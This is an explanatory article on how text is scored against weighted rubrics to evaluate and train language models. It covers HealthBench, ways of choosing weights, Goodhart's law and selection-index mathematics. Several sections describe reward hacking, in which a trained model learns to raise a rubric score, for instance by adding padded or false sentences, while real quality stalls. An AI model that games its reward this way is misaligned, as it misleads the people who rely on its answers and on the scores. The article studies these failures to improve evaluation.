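# Weighted scoring of text on several criteria, and how optimisation games the dominant ones

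## Scoring a text on several criteria

Scoring a text on several criteria means judging it on stated qualities, such as accuracy, completeness and concision, and then combining the judgements into one number. Teachers grade essays this way. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use the same method to compare models and increasingly to train them. A grader scores each answer the model writes, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A single number makes it possible to rank two answers when one is more accurate and the other more complete. But it loses information, because the total can rise by the same amount whether every quality improved or one improved a lot while the others got worse.

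A criterion is one stated quality on which a text receives a score, and its weight is the number that multiplies that score. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually with weights. The judge is the person or model that decides how far a text meets each criterion, and the aggregation is the rule that combines the separate scores into one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI researchers use rubrics, traces them to educational measurement. It defines a rubric as a tool that breaks quality into separate parts that different judges can check independently and reproducibly.

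### The weighted sum

The simplest common aggregation is the weighted sum. With K criteria it is

S = w1·s1 + w2·s2 + ... + wK·sK

where s1 is the text's score on the first criterion, w1 is that criterion's weight, and so on. If accuracy has weight 3 and concision weight 1, a text that scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for concision gets 3·8 + 1·5 = 29. One more mark for accuracy is worth three for concision. The weights, whoever chooses them, are exchange rates of this kind, and they allow compensation: a text can make up for failure on one criterion with points from others.

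Many rubrics for AI-written text replace marks out of ten with yes-or-no criteria, because judges agree more readily on whether an answer mentions a drug interaction than on whether its completeness deserves a 6 or a 7. Each s is then 1 or 0. Questions differ in how many criteria they have, so the formula also divides by the total weight on offer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, who trained models on rubric scores, use this version:

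score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

An answer that meets every criterion gets 1, and one that meets none gets 0.

A rubric may also need a criterion for a fault, such as "invents a citation", which a good answer should fail. Gunjal and colleagues reword each fault as something to achieve ("avoids misinformation") and give it an ordinary positive weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights, with the same effect. An answer earns the points whenever it avoids the fault, and the divisor is the sum of all the weights with the minus signs dropped. The other convention subtracts points when the fault occurs and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone. The two conventions always rank answers to the same question identically, but they differ in where zero lies. An answer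 that does nothing avoids every fault, so it scores above zero under the first convention and zero under the second.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses the subtracting convention. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending in a message that the model under test must answer. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 distinct criteria for HealthBench's rubrics. Each criterion has a value from −10 to +10, excluding 0. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares a Chinese medical benchmark with HealthBench, reports that each HealthBench conversation has its own list of criteria, with a median of 11. Each criterion also has one of five labels: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following.

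The judge is normally a language model, GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's own set-up. It reads the conversation and the answer and decides whether each criterion holds. The score for a conversation is the sum of the points for the criteria that hold, including penalties, divided by the positive points available. The benchmark score is the average over conversations, clipped to the range 0 to 1. Because each conversation counts equally, a 5-point criterion affects the benchmark score more in a conversation with 20 positive points than in one with 60.

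One case shows how the points behave. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, tested their company's medical assistant on a message from a clinician whose haemophilia patient was still bleeding into a joint, with falling blood pressure. The part of the rubric that they print has four criteria:

- tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences (+10)
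- fails to direct the user to emergency help (−10)
- mentions fluid resuscitation (+7)
- gives specific dosing for factor replacement (+8)

The assistant mentioned fluids, gave no dose and never said to call anyone. It therefore scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. An opening sentence telling the clinician to call the rapid response team would have earned the first 10 points and avoided the 10-point penalty, raising the score to 17 out of 25, or 0.68. That sentence is worth 20 points in total because it affects two criteria, but the rubric doesn't list this combined value.

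Ravichandran and colleagues apply the cut-off to each score, raising negative scores to 0 before averaging, while Shi and colleagues apply it only to the final average. Under the first rule, a bad answer and a dangerous one can both get 0, so an average of such scores doesn't reflect the difference between them.

HealthBench sets no minimum on any criterion, so only the size of the penalties limits how far points on some criteria can make up for failures on others. Some designers therefore make penalties large. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that gather clinical evidence, an agent loses 6 points for one invented citation and earns 5 for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right.

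### Two answers, scored by hand

Suppose that the question is "Why do we have leap years?"

Answer A: "A year lasts about 365 and a quarter days, so the calendar gains a day every fourth year to keep the seasons in place."

Answer B is the same sentence with another after it: "Century years are an exception: 1900 had no 29 February, and neither did 2000."

The century rule is real, and B is right about 1900. But 2000 was a leap year. A small rubric, scored the HealthBench way, gives this result:

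| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a year is about a quarter of a day longer than 365 days | +5 | yes | yes |
| Says that the extra day keeps the seasons in place | +3 | yes | yes |
| Mentions that century years follow a special rule | +4 | no | yes |
| Uses no more than thirty words | +2 | yes | no |
| Contains a false statement | −3 | no | yes |
| Total, out of 14 | | 10 (0.71) | 9 (0.64) |

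A wins by a point. If the weight of the century rule rises from 4 to 6 and the other weights stay the same, the possible total becomes 16. A still has 10 points (0.63), but B now has 11 (0.69) and wins, even though the texts and the judge's verdicts haven't changed.

The first two criteria hold most of the positive points, but they don't affect which answer wins because both answers meet them. The result depends on B's extra sentence, which gains the century points but loses the brevity points and incurs the penalty. A wins as long as the brevity points and the penalty together (2 + 3) are more than the weight of the century rule.

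This rubric also has a flaw, because it gives a blank page 2 points out of 14 for containing fewer than thirty words. Under the convention that awards points for avoided faults, the blank page would earn 5 out of 17. *EvidenceAgentBench* checks for this flaw by having the judge assess an empty answer against every criterion, each of which must be marked as not met.

### Three ways to optimise a score

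Slightly wrong weights do limited harm in a rubric that only ranks finished answers. They matter more in an optimisation loop, where someone repeatedly generates text, scores it, and then selects or updates something to raise the score. Three kinds of loop are relevant here, and they differ in what they change.

Reinforcement learning changes the model. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write sixteen answers to each question, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, scored them against the rubric. A training algorithm then adjusted the first model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, to make answers that scored above the rest of their group more likely and those that scored below less likely. (Parameters are often called "weights" too, but here the word refers only to rubrics.) The model being trained is called the policy, and the score it receives is called the reward. The policy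 keeps the habits that the rubric rewards, even when it answers questions that have no rubric.

In best-of-n selection, the model writes n drafts, a judge scores them all, and the user sees the winner. The model itself doesn't change. The method is attractive because checking a draft often takes less work than producing a better one. Chen and colleagues describe a version for software that uses a rubric to rank candidate code fixes without running them. The result can never be better than the best draft in the pool, on the rubric or otherwise.

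In repeated revision, the judge reports which criteria a draft misses, the writer revises the draft to meet them, and the cycle repeats. In TICK, a system covered in Chen and colleagues' survey, a model turns the user's instruction into a yes-or-no checklist, marks its own answer against it and rewrites the answer accordingly. A person revising an essay to meet a marking scheme follows the same process.

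Any of these methods could produce the leap-year answers. A writer revising answer A to gain the century points might arrive at answer B. The revision loop would discard the extra sentence with a weight of 4 and keep it with a weight of 6. Best-of-two selection would make the same choices. With reinforcement learning, a policy repeatedly rewarded for such sentences would also learn to add them to its answers on other subjects, whether or not they were true.

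### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A rubric score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality somebody wants. Gaming, which AI researchers usually call reward hacking, means raising the proxy while that quality stagnates or falls. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because a training algorithm that follows the score has no other information about quality.

The standard reference for this problem comes from central banking, and *Whither Now?* (Goodhart, 1997), a memoir by the economist Charles Goodhart, recounts how it arose. In 1970 Goodhart and colleagues at the Bank of England found a fairly stable statistical equation for how much money people and firms wanted to hold. If it was right, the Bank could control monetary growth through interest rates instead of direct limits on lending, and in 1971 it moved to do so. Banks, now free to compete, offered much better rates on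 deposits. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the equation implied, and the equation broke down within a couple of years. Critics blamed lax policy, while Goodhart attributes much of it to the change in how banks behaved. The equation for a narrower measure of money held up. In other developed countries, Goodhart found that the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had picked as its main indicator.

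Goodhart made this point as a joke in a footnote to *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia (reprinted in Goodhart, 1984). As Goodhart (2006) words it, a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, dates from the 1990s.

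The law describes a tendency, not how far or how soon a given proxy will fail. The narrower measure is relevant to rubrics, though, because its relationship held while nobody was targeting it, even as the targeted one broke. Researchers who suspect gaming likewise look at criteria or judges that were not used in the optimisation.

### Three faults behind a misleading score

Suppose a reader prefers answer A because all of it is true. Answer B can still score higher for three separate reasons.

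A judge can misapply a criterion. If it does not know that 2000 was a leap year, B is not penalised and scores 12 out of 14 against A's 10. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges give undeserved credit in a few recurring ways: accepting half of a two-part requirement, counting something that the answer only implies, or passing an answer that is on the right topic but does not make the required claim. On science questions, they found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three stronger models on about 76 percent of criteria, and in nearly 20 percent of cases it gave credit that the majority refused. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed 92 percent of the time. The three stronger models can also be wrong, but the gap between the two judges is large.

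The rubric may also leave a quality out. If the line about false statements is deleted, B again scores 12 out of 14, this time with a judge who makes no mistakes. Such omissions are hard to avoid, because it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. Even in HealthBench, by Mahmoud and colleagues' count, about 76 percent of the weight is for the presence of something and only about 22 percent is for correctness or things an answer should avoid. A list of desirable contents can also easily miss length. HealthBench Professional, a related set of 525 cases built around clinicians' queries, adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, for any fixed, finite list of criteria, the rubric's score is uncorrelated with some possible standard of quality. That rules out a universal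 rubric, but the proof does not show that anybody holds that standard, so it is less damaging to a rubric written for a single question.

Finally, the aggregation can combine the criteria badly even when the criteria are sound and the judge is accurate. Suppose the line about false statements is restored, but with a penalty of 1 point instead of 3. The judge catches the error and B loses 1 point, but B still wins by 11 to 10. Reweighting would fix this case but not every case, because a plain sum counts each criterion independently, and some criteria depend on others. For example, credit for the correct dose makes little sense when the answer names the wrong drug.

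Careless judging and a missing criterion need different remedies, a better judge for the first and a new criterion for the second. To tell these faults apart, Mahmoud and colleagues first have stronger judges rescore the same answers with the same rubric and formula, so that any difference in scores must come from the judging. They then ask strong judges to compare answers without the rubric. If those judges prefer the answer that the rubric ranks lower, the rubric is at fault, but the comparison cannot show whether it omits the quality that suffered or gives it too little weight. Checking the list of criteria for that quality settles the question.

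## How the weights are chosen

In the leap-year example, raising the weight of the century rule from 4 to 6 changed the winner, and the question doesn't determine which weight is right. In practice, weights come from experts, language models, data on human preferences, or a default that gives every criterion the same weight.

### Equal weights

By default, every criterion has the same weight, so the score is the share of criteria that the text meets. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, describe this as common practice and illustrate its weakness with a question about the capital of France. One criterion covers correctness and several others cover presentation, so a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing line outscores a plain "Paris". In their second example, three criteria require a recommendation in slightly different ways, so one recommendation earns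 credit three times.

Even when all criteria have equal weights, whoever writes the rubric decides how much each quality counts by choosing how many criteria assess it.

There is nonetheless a serious argument for equal weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared ways of predicting outcomes, such as how well graduate students would do, from a few measures, such as test scores and earlier grades. Putting the measures on a common scale and adding them up gave better predictions than expert judges did. In some data sets it also beat weights that were fitted statistically to one sample and then applied to another, because fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample they came from. Including the right measures and knowing whether a higher value on each predicted a better or worse outcome mattered most.

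The exact weights can matter little. Suppose that three criteria vary independently and by the same amount. A total with weights of 3, 2 and 1 then has a correlation of 0.93 with an unweighted sum. If each pair of criteria instead has a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the two totals rises to 0.98.

### Points from experts

Experts can set the weights directly, as physicians did for HealthBench with points from −10 to +10. ResearcherBench is a set of 65 questions for testing AI systems that search and summarise research. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that experienced AI researchers designed the benchmark's 931 criteria, with weights from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding).

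The range of the scale matters as much as the points experts assign within it, because the scale's designer has already limited how much more one criterion can count than another. On ResearcherBench, three nice-to-have details always make up for one missing core finding. On HealthBench, a physician can make one criterion worth as much as ten others.

Having experts assign points takes a lot of work, because every new question needs its own criteria and points. Most of the other methods try to avoid this work.

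### Importance labels

One method that takes less work is to sort the criteria into rough categories and give each category a weight. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the rubrics and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a fault to avoid). They then assigned these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 by hand.

The labels are easy to understand, but the weights don't quite match their meanings. Meeting one important criterion and one optional criterion exactly makes up for missing an essential one. The weights are also closer to equal than the labels suggest. In the medical training set, about 31 percent of the criteria are essential, and they hold about 42 percent of the points under this conversion.

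Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge combine the criteria itself. They gave it the whole rubric, including the labels, and it gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall in their tests, and the designer doesn't have to tune any weights. However, the rating doesn't show how the judge traded one criterion against another.

### Numbers from a language model

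A language model can also assign the weights. It receives the question and the full list of criteria in a single prompt and returns a weight for each criterion. This takes little compute, and the weights can differ from one question to the next.

Yang and colleagues argue that asking a language model for all the weights in one reply is too demanding, because the model has to compare all the criteria with one another and express the result as numbers. They cite earlier research in which language models gave inconsistent numerical ratings and their judgements were biased towards the ones before. Some systems ask the model several times and average the replies.

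Weights can reflect how certain the judge is about each criterion rather than how important the criterion is. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) put each criterion to the judge in six wordings and lower its weight when the verdicts disagree. They use about 2,000 judgements with known answers to calibrate the scale. They report that the resulting scores match human preferences better than equally weighted scores do. The method reduces the influence of unreliable verdicts, but tone and helpfulness tend to lose weight, even where the user cares about them most, because they are harder to judge than format.

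### Weights fitted to human judgements

Where people have already graded or compared texts, a statistical fit can find the weights that best reproduce their verdicts. The cleanest example uses RiceChem, a data set of 1,240 student answers to four exam questions from a chemistry course. It includes the teaching assistants' scores and a record of which criteria each answer met, but not the weights. Rao and Callison-Burch recovered the weights by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors in the predicted scores. The recovered weights are close to whole numbers, and for three of the four questions they account for at least 98.5 percent of the variation in scores. The fit is presumably this good because the assistants scored the answers by adding up points.

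People who judge a chatbot's answers usually aren't adding up points. An early large attempt to find weights for such judgements came from the chip maker NVIDIA. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected human ratings of about 21,000 responses, from 0 to 4, on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They used the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts the five ratings for a new response. To get a single number for training a chatbot, they combined three of them:

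goodness = 0.65·helpfulness + 0.8·correctness + 0.45·coherence

These weights were chosen because they best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. The model card for NVIDIA's *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*, the released reward model, recommends weighting all five ratings. It keeps the three weights above and adds 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity, so a response loses points for including more detail than the prompt asked for.

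These weights are less precise than they look. RewardBench is also the benchmark on which the researchers report the reward model's accuracy, so a good fit there is weak evidence that the same weights would suit other prompts. Correctness and helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.94, so swapping their weights would change few rankings. The helpfulness ratings also already reflected the other criteria, because annotators were rating "overall helpfulness".

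Later in 2024, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tried scoring without a weighted sum in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. A reward model trained on the helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0 percent on RewardBench, against 92.4 percent for one trained on all five ratings. The five-rating model was still better on the hardest chat comparisons, by 85.5 to 84.2 percent. Using a single rating removes the need to choose weights, but the annotators still make a trade-off between criteria when they rate helpfulness, and a developer who disagrees with it has no weight to adjust.

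### Comparing criteria two at a time

Pairwise comparison breaks the choice of weights into many small judgements. For each pair of criteria, someone says which matters more and by what ratio, and a calculation turns the answers into weights. Thomas Saaty developed the method in the 1970s as the analytic hierarchy process, and businesses and governments have used it for decisions such as where to build a factory.

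Suppose that a rubric has three criteria. Accuracy (A) matters more than completeness (B), completeness matters more than concision (C), and accuracy also matters more than concision. If "matters more" always means a ratio of 3, the judgements form this table, in which each entry says how many times as important the row's criterion is as the column's:

| | A | B | C | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
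| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.58 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.28 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.14 |

If the judgements were perfectly consistent, every entry would be the ratio of two weights. Multiplying each entry in A's row by the weight of its column's criterion would give A's weight each time, so the three products would add up to three times A's weight. The same would hold for B and C.

Real judgements rarely fit that well, so the method relaxes the requirement. It finds positive weights for which every row adds up to the same multiple of its own weight, without fixing the multiple in advance. For A, the sum is 1·0.584 + 3·0.281 + 3·0.135 = 1.832, which is about 3.136 times 0.584. The rows for B and C give the same multiple. Such a set of weights is called an eigenvector of the table, and the multiple is its eigenvalue. A table of this kind has several eigenvalues, and the all-positive weights belong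 to the largest.

A perfect fit would give an eigenvalue of 3, the number of criteria, and any misfit pushes it higher. Saaty's consistency index divides the excess by the number of criteria minus one:

(3.136 − 3) / (3 − 1) = 0.068

The three judgements put the criteria in a clear order and are inconsistent only in their ratios. If A is three times as important as B, and B three times as important as C, then A should be nine times as important as C, but the table gives the ratio as three. The weights are a compromise, in which A has 2.08 times the weight of B and 4.33 times the weight of C.

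The judgements really contradict each other if C matters more than A while the other two judgements stay the same. The preferences then run in a circle, which no set of weights can match. The eigenvalue rises to 4.333 and the index to 0.667, about ten times as high as before, and all three weights come out equal. Yang and colleagues prove that when the judgements form a clear order, the weights always keep it, however much the ratio inflates the index.

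The choice of ratio can also change which answer wins, even when the order of importance stays the same. With a ratio of 2 instead of 3, the weights become 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. An answer that meets only B and C then beats one that meets only A, by 0.51 to 0.49. With a ratio of 3, it loses by 0.42 to 0.58.

### Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting

In October 2026 Yang and colleagues published a version of this method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, in which a language model makes the comparisons. They give the model, normally GPT-4.1, the question, the whole rubric and two of its criteria. It picks the criterion that should carry the larger penalty if an answer fails it, or picks neither. Language models tend to favour an option because of its position, so the researchers present each pair in both orders and record a preference only if the two replies agree. Every recorded preference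 gets the same ratio.

The program then compares the consistency index with the average for random tables of the same size. If the index is too high relative to that average, the program gives the model its earlier replies and reasons and has it compare all the pairs again. The new comparisons replace the old ones only if they are more consistent. A rubric with ten criteria needs 90 queries per round, but the weights can then be used for any number of answers to that question.

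The researchers tested the method on six benchmarks of answer pairs, with the better answer in each pair marked. Every method used the same criteria and the same yes-or-no verdicts, so only the weights differed. The table shows how often the better answer got the higher score. "Direct numbers" means GPT-4.1 assigned all the weights in one reply, and "labels" is the scheme of Gunjal and colleagues.

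| Benchmark | Equal weights | Direct numbers | Labels | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.816 | 0.818 |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.746 | 0.762 |

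Direct numbers did worse than equal weights on two of the six benchmarks, and their average gain across all six was only about 0.2 percentage points. Labels gained 1.5 points and pairwise comparison gained 2.6. Labels therefore achieve more than half the improvement of pairwise comparison with far less computation, which may be enough for many purposes.

Asking about one pair at a time seems essential. Putting all the pairs into one prompt lowered accuracy on JudgeBench from 0.783 to 0.758, slightly below the accuracy with equal weights.

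The exact gains warrant caution, partly because the researchers chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which favours their own method. The choice of ratio was probably not decisive, since every ratio of 2 or more that they tried beat the strongest rival on average across four benchmarks. The gain also depends on the judge. With Gemini 3.5 Flash checking the criteria, accuracy on the RM-Bench chat questions rose only from 0.739 to 0.742. With GPT-4.1-mini, pairwise weights did slightly worse than equal weights on ResearchQA.

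Yang and colleagues then used the scores to train three small Qwen models on questions from real chatbot conversations. The figures below are win rates against reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length:

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

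Pairwise weights also beat equal weights for all three models on the two other benchmarks. But GPT-4.1 both chose the weights and judged the trained models' answers, so some of the improvement may come from the models moving towards GPT-4.1's priorities. This objection applies less to the pair tests, because their labels don't come from GPT-4.1's judgement of the trained models.

### How well equal weights hold up

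These results partly support Dawes. Equal weights came within about 4 percentage points of the best method on every benchmark, and they beat the most obvious alternative on two of them.

In training, as in Dawes's data, the choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. Gunjal and colleagues trained a model without the importance labels, and it scored 38.8 percent on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, against 37.2 percent with the labels. They regard the difference as minimal. When they kept only the essential criteria, the score was 34.9 percent. Reweighting also failed to help in another trial, discussed later with other ways of combining scores.

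The training results from Yang and colleagues suggest the opposite of what Dawes found, possibly because rubrics differ from his data. Dawes used a few measures that researchers had chosen for their relevance. A rubric written by a language model can contain trivial or near-duplicate criteria, and equal weighting gives each of them the same weight as any other criterion.

The two settings also use the total differently. Dawes asked how well a total tracked an outcome across many people, and for that purpose a correlation of 0.93 between two sets of totals is very high. A rubric is often used to pick the better of two answers. If the scores follow a bell curve, two totals that correlate at 0.93 still disagree about the better answer in roughly 12 percent of random pairs. Disagreement may be more common in training, which compares several answers from the same model to the same question. These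 answers are often similar, so modest changes in the weights could reverse more of the comparisons.

### When a rubric leaves the winner open

Weights matter only when the criteria conflict. If one answer is better on some criteria and worse on none, it wins under any positive weights. In all other cases the result depends on a trade-off, and many rubrics never state one.

For example, suppose the people writing the rubric for the leap-year answers agree on everything except the century rule, which they think is worth somewhere between 4 and 6 points. Answer A's lead is 5 minus that weight, so it ranges from +1 to −1, and this range doesn't determine a winner. If they could agree on a range from 3 to 4 points, A would win at every weight in it.

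Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, turn this into a general test. They calculate A's score minus B's under every weighting the rubric allows (the admissible weightings) and note the lowest and highest results. If both are above zero, the rubric supports A, and if both are below zero, it supports B. If the interval between them includes zero, a judge who names a winner must have added an assumption. The researchers call this silent value completion when the judge doesn't state the assumption.

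TradeoffBench, a benchmark released in November 2026, measures how often this happens. It contains 4,200 pairs of short answers to simple tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion, with five yes-or-no criteria for comparing them. In the main test, the judges saw only which answer was ahead on each criterion, not the answers themselves, so they couldn't misjudge the text. They were told to name a winner only if one answer was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, and not to invent weights or count criteria.

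Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, handled every clear case correctly. Depending on the model, they still named a winner in 9 to 81 percent of the 1,345 pairs with a conflict.

Part of this was position bias. GLM-4-9B, the model with the 81 percent figure, often chose the same position again after the researchers swapped the two answers. But in 577 cases across the models, a judge chose the same answer after the swap, and it was always the one ahead on more criteria. Equal weights would give the same result, although the instructions had ruled them out.

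Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. Three open-weight models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements of conflicts. GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger model that read the full answers, never broke it in 400. However, reasoning can't recover a preference that the rubric's authors never expressed. When the instructions left the trade-off open, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of the same 400 cases, and in 119 of those it didn't mention the assumption behind its choice.

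Even a judge that follows the rule can disagree with people about the scores that go into it. Pan and colleagues showed this with MultiPref, a data set in which people rated answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also gave an overall preference. They applied the same rule to 2,707 comparisons, naming a winner only when no criterion favoured the other answer. The result contradicted a rater's overall preference in 0.6 percent of cases when the rule used that rater's own scores for the criteria. The figure rose to 28.8 percent when it used the average scores of the other raters, and careful weighting can do little about disagreement that large.

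Equal weights are an acceptable way to settle a conflict if the designer says so. Pan and colleagues' figures for another data set, HUMAINE, give an indication of how often equal weights settle a conflict as a person would. In HUMAINE, people compared chatbots on four broad criteria and also picked an overall winner. In 78 percent of about 30,000 comparisons, one chatbot was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, so the weights made no difference. The result contradicted the person's overall choice in only 0.9 percent of those cases. In roughly another 10 percent of the comparisons, the criteria conflicted and equal weights settled the conflict. The published counts imply that the result contradicted the person's choice in about 11 percent of these.

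Asking people for their trade-offs doesn't necessarily do better. For each of 80 raters in MultiPref, the researchers took up to four earlier choices between conflicting answers and ruled out the weights that didn't fit them. No weights fitted the choices of two raters. For the others, the remaining weights determined the preferred answer in 110 more comparisons. The rater had a clear overall preference in 106 of these, and the weights got 16 of them wrong.

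## Why a criterion's weight is not its influence

Even when everyone agrees on the weights, they don't fully determine how much each criterion affects which text wins. In the leap-year rubric, the criterion worth the most points had no effect on the result, because both answers met it. A weight multiplies the differences between texts, so a criterion's influence also depends on how far the texts differ on it. Correlation between criteria also affects their influence. If thorough drafts tend to be long, selecting for completeness works against concision.

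Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate both effects with a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration and gives each a weight of one third. If publication scores have seven times the variance of the others and all three are independent, publications account for 78 percent of the variance in the total, and teaching and administration for less than 2 percent each. The dean can correct this by putting the three scores on a common scale. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each then accounts for 66 percent of the variance, against 23 percent for publications, even though the weights are still equal. (The percentages overlap, so they total more than 100.)

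### How selection moves each criterion

Plant and animal breeders also select on several qualities at once, and they worked out the general rule. Smith (1936), in *A Discriminant Function for Plant Selection*, and Hazel (1943), in *The Genetic Basis for Constructing Selection Indexes*, developed the theory of selecting on a weighted sum of traits. Best-of-n selection is simpler than breeding because the reader gets the winning draft itself, not offspring that inherit only part of their parents' advantage.

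Suppose that the scores of a model's drafts follow a joint normal distribution, the bell curve for several quantities at once. Let w be the list of weights and C the table of covariances. The covariance of two criteria is their correlation times both standard deviations, and a criterion's covariance with itself is its variance. The rule then follows in three steps:

1. The total score has variance wᵀCw, which means the sum, over every pair of criteria, of both weights times the covariance.
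2. The covariance of criterion j with the total is (Cw)j, the sum of its covariances with all the criteria, each multiplied by that criterion's weight. Dividing by the variance of the total gives a slope: for each point by which a draft's total beats the average, its score on criterion j beats the average by (Cw)j / wᵀCw points.
3. The best of n drafts has a total that is, on average, i standard deviations above the mean. This number i, the selection intensity, depends only on n. It is about 0.56 for the better of two drafts and 1.77 for the best of sixteen.

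Multiplying the slope by the gain in the total, i·√(wᵀCw), gives the average change in criterion j:

change in j = i·(Cw)j / √(wᵀCw)

Take three criteria with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Completeness and concision have a correlation of −0.6, and the other pairs are uncorrelated.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Concision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
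| Covariance with the total | 0.020 | 0.204 | −0.016 |
| Average change, best of 16 | +0.14 | +1.38 | −0.11 |
| Share of the gain in the total | 15% | 90% | −5% |

Accuracy has half the weight but supplies only 15 percent of the gain. Concision gets worse even though the rubric rewards it, because its covariance with the total is slightly negative. Its own weight contributes 0.2·0.64 = 0.128 to that covariance, while completeness contributes 0.3·(−0.48) = −0.144. A weight above 0.225 on concision would stop the decline.

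Accuracy gains much less from extra weight. Doubling its weight to 1.0 raises the gain only from 0.14 to 0.23, and ignoring the other criteria would raise it to 0.35, because the drafts' accuracy scores hardly differ. This is a fault when a small difference in the score reflects an error that matters greatly to the reader, such as a wrong dose. It isn't a fault when the drafts really are about equally accurate, because selection then has little to improve.

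Spread matters in the same way for yes-or-no criteria, even though their scores don't follow a bell curve. If a share p of the drafts meets the criterion, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.5 when half the drafts meet it and about 0.1 when 1% or 99% do.

Reinforcement learning initially shifts scores in the same direction. If scores follow a bell curve and training rewards the total while penalising drift from the original model, the ideal result also shifts each criterion's average score in proportion to (Cw)j. But training changes the drafts, and therefore the covariances, so the formula predicts the early steps better than the final outcome.

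### Counting the same quality twice

Positive correlation with other criteria gives a criterion more influence than its weight suggests, the opposite of the effect of the conflict between completeness and concision. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) write this out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* for scores with a standard deviation of 1, where a criterion's covariance with the total is its own weight plus the sum of each other criterion's weight times its correlation with that criterion.

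In the earlier rubric with three versions of the same requirement for a recommendation, the correlations between the versions' scores are close to 1, so each version's influence is about three times its weight. When criteria overlap only partly, each one's influence includes only part of the others' weight.

Olaleye and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to call software functions and scored it on accuracy, format, length and structure. From the correlations during training, they calculate that overlap between criteria would account for 34 percent of the variance of the weighted sum with two criteria, 49 percent with three and 57 percent with four. Much of this overlap arose because the scoring rules gave the model nothing for the other criteria when its accuracy score was zero.

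Whether overlap between criteria is a distortion depends on what the weights are supposed to mean. If a weight is an exchange rate between criteria, the sum already does what the designer asked, and correlation needs no correction. If a weight is supposed to be a criterion's share of influence, overlap makes the actual share differ from the stated one. Clear wording and good organisation may be correlated because careful writers manage both, and a reader may value each for its own sake. Two criteria that both require a recommendation may be just as correlated, but they reward the same thing twice. To tell these cases apart, the designer has to examine the criteria, not just the scores.

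### Halo effects

Scores on unrelated criteria can still be correlated if the judge's verdict on one affects its verdicts on the others. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920 in officers' ratings of their subordinates, where the scores for separate traits were too highly correlated to be believable. A fluent answer may get extra credit for accuracy in the same way. A halo effect could partly explain the close match between correctness and helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2*, though correctness also makes answers more helpful.

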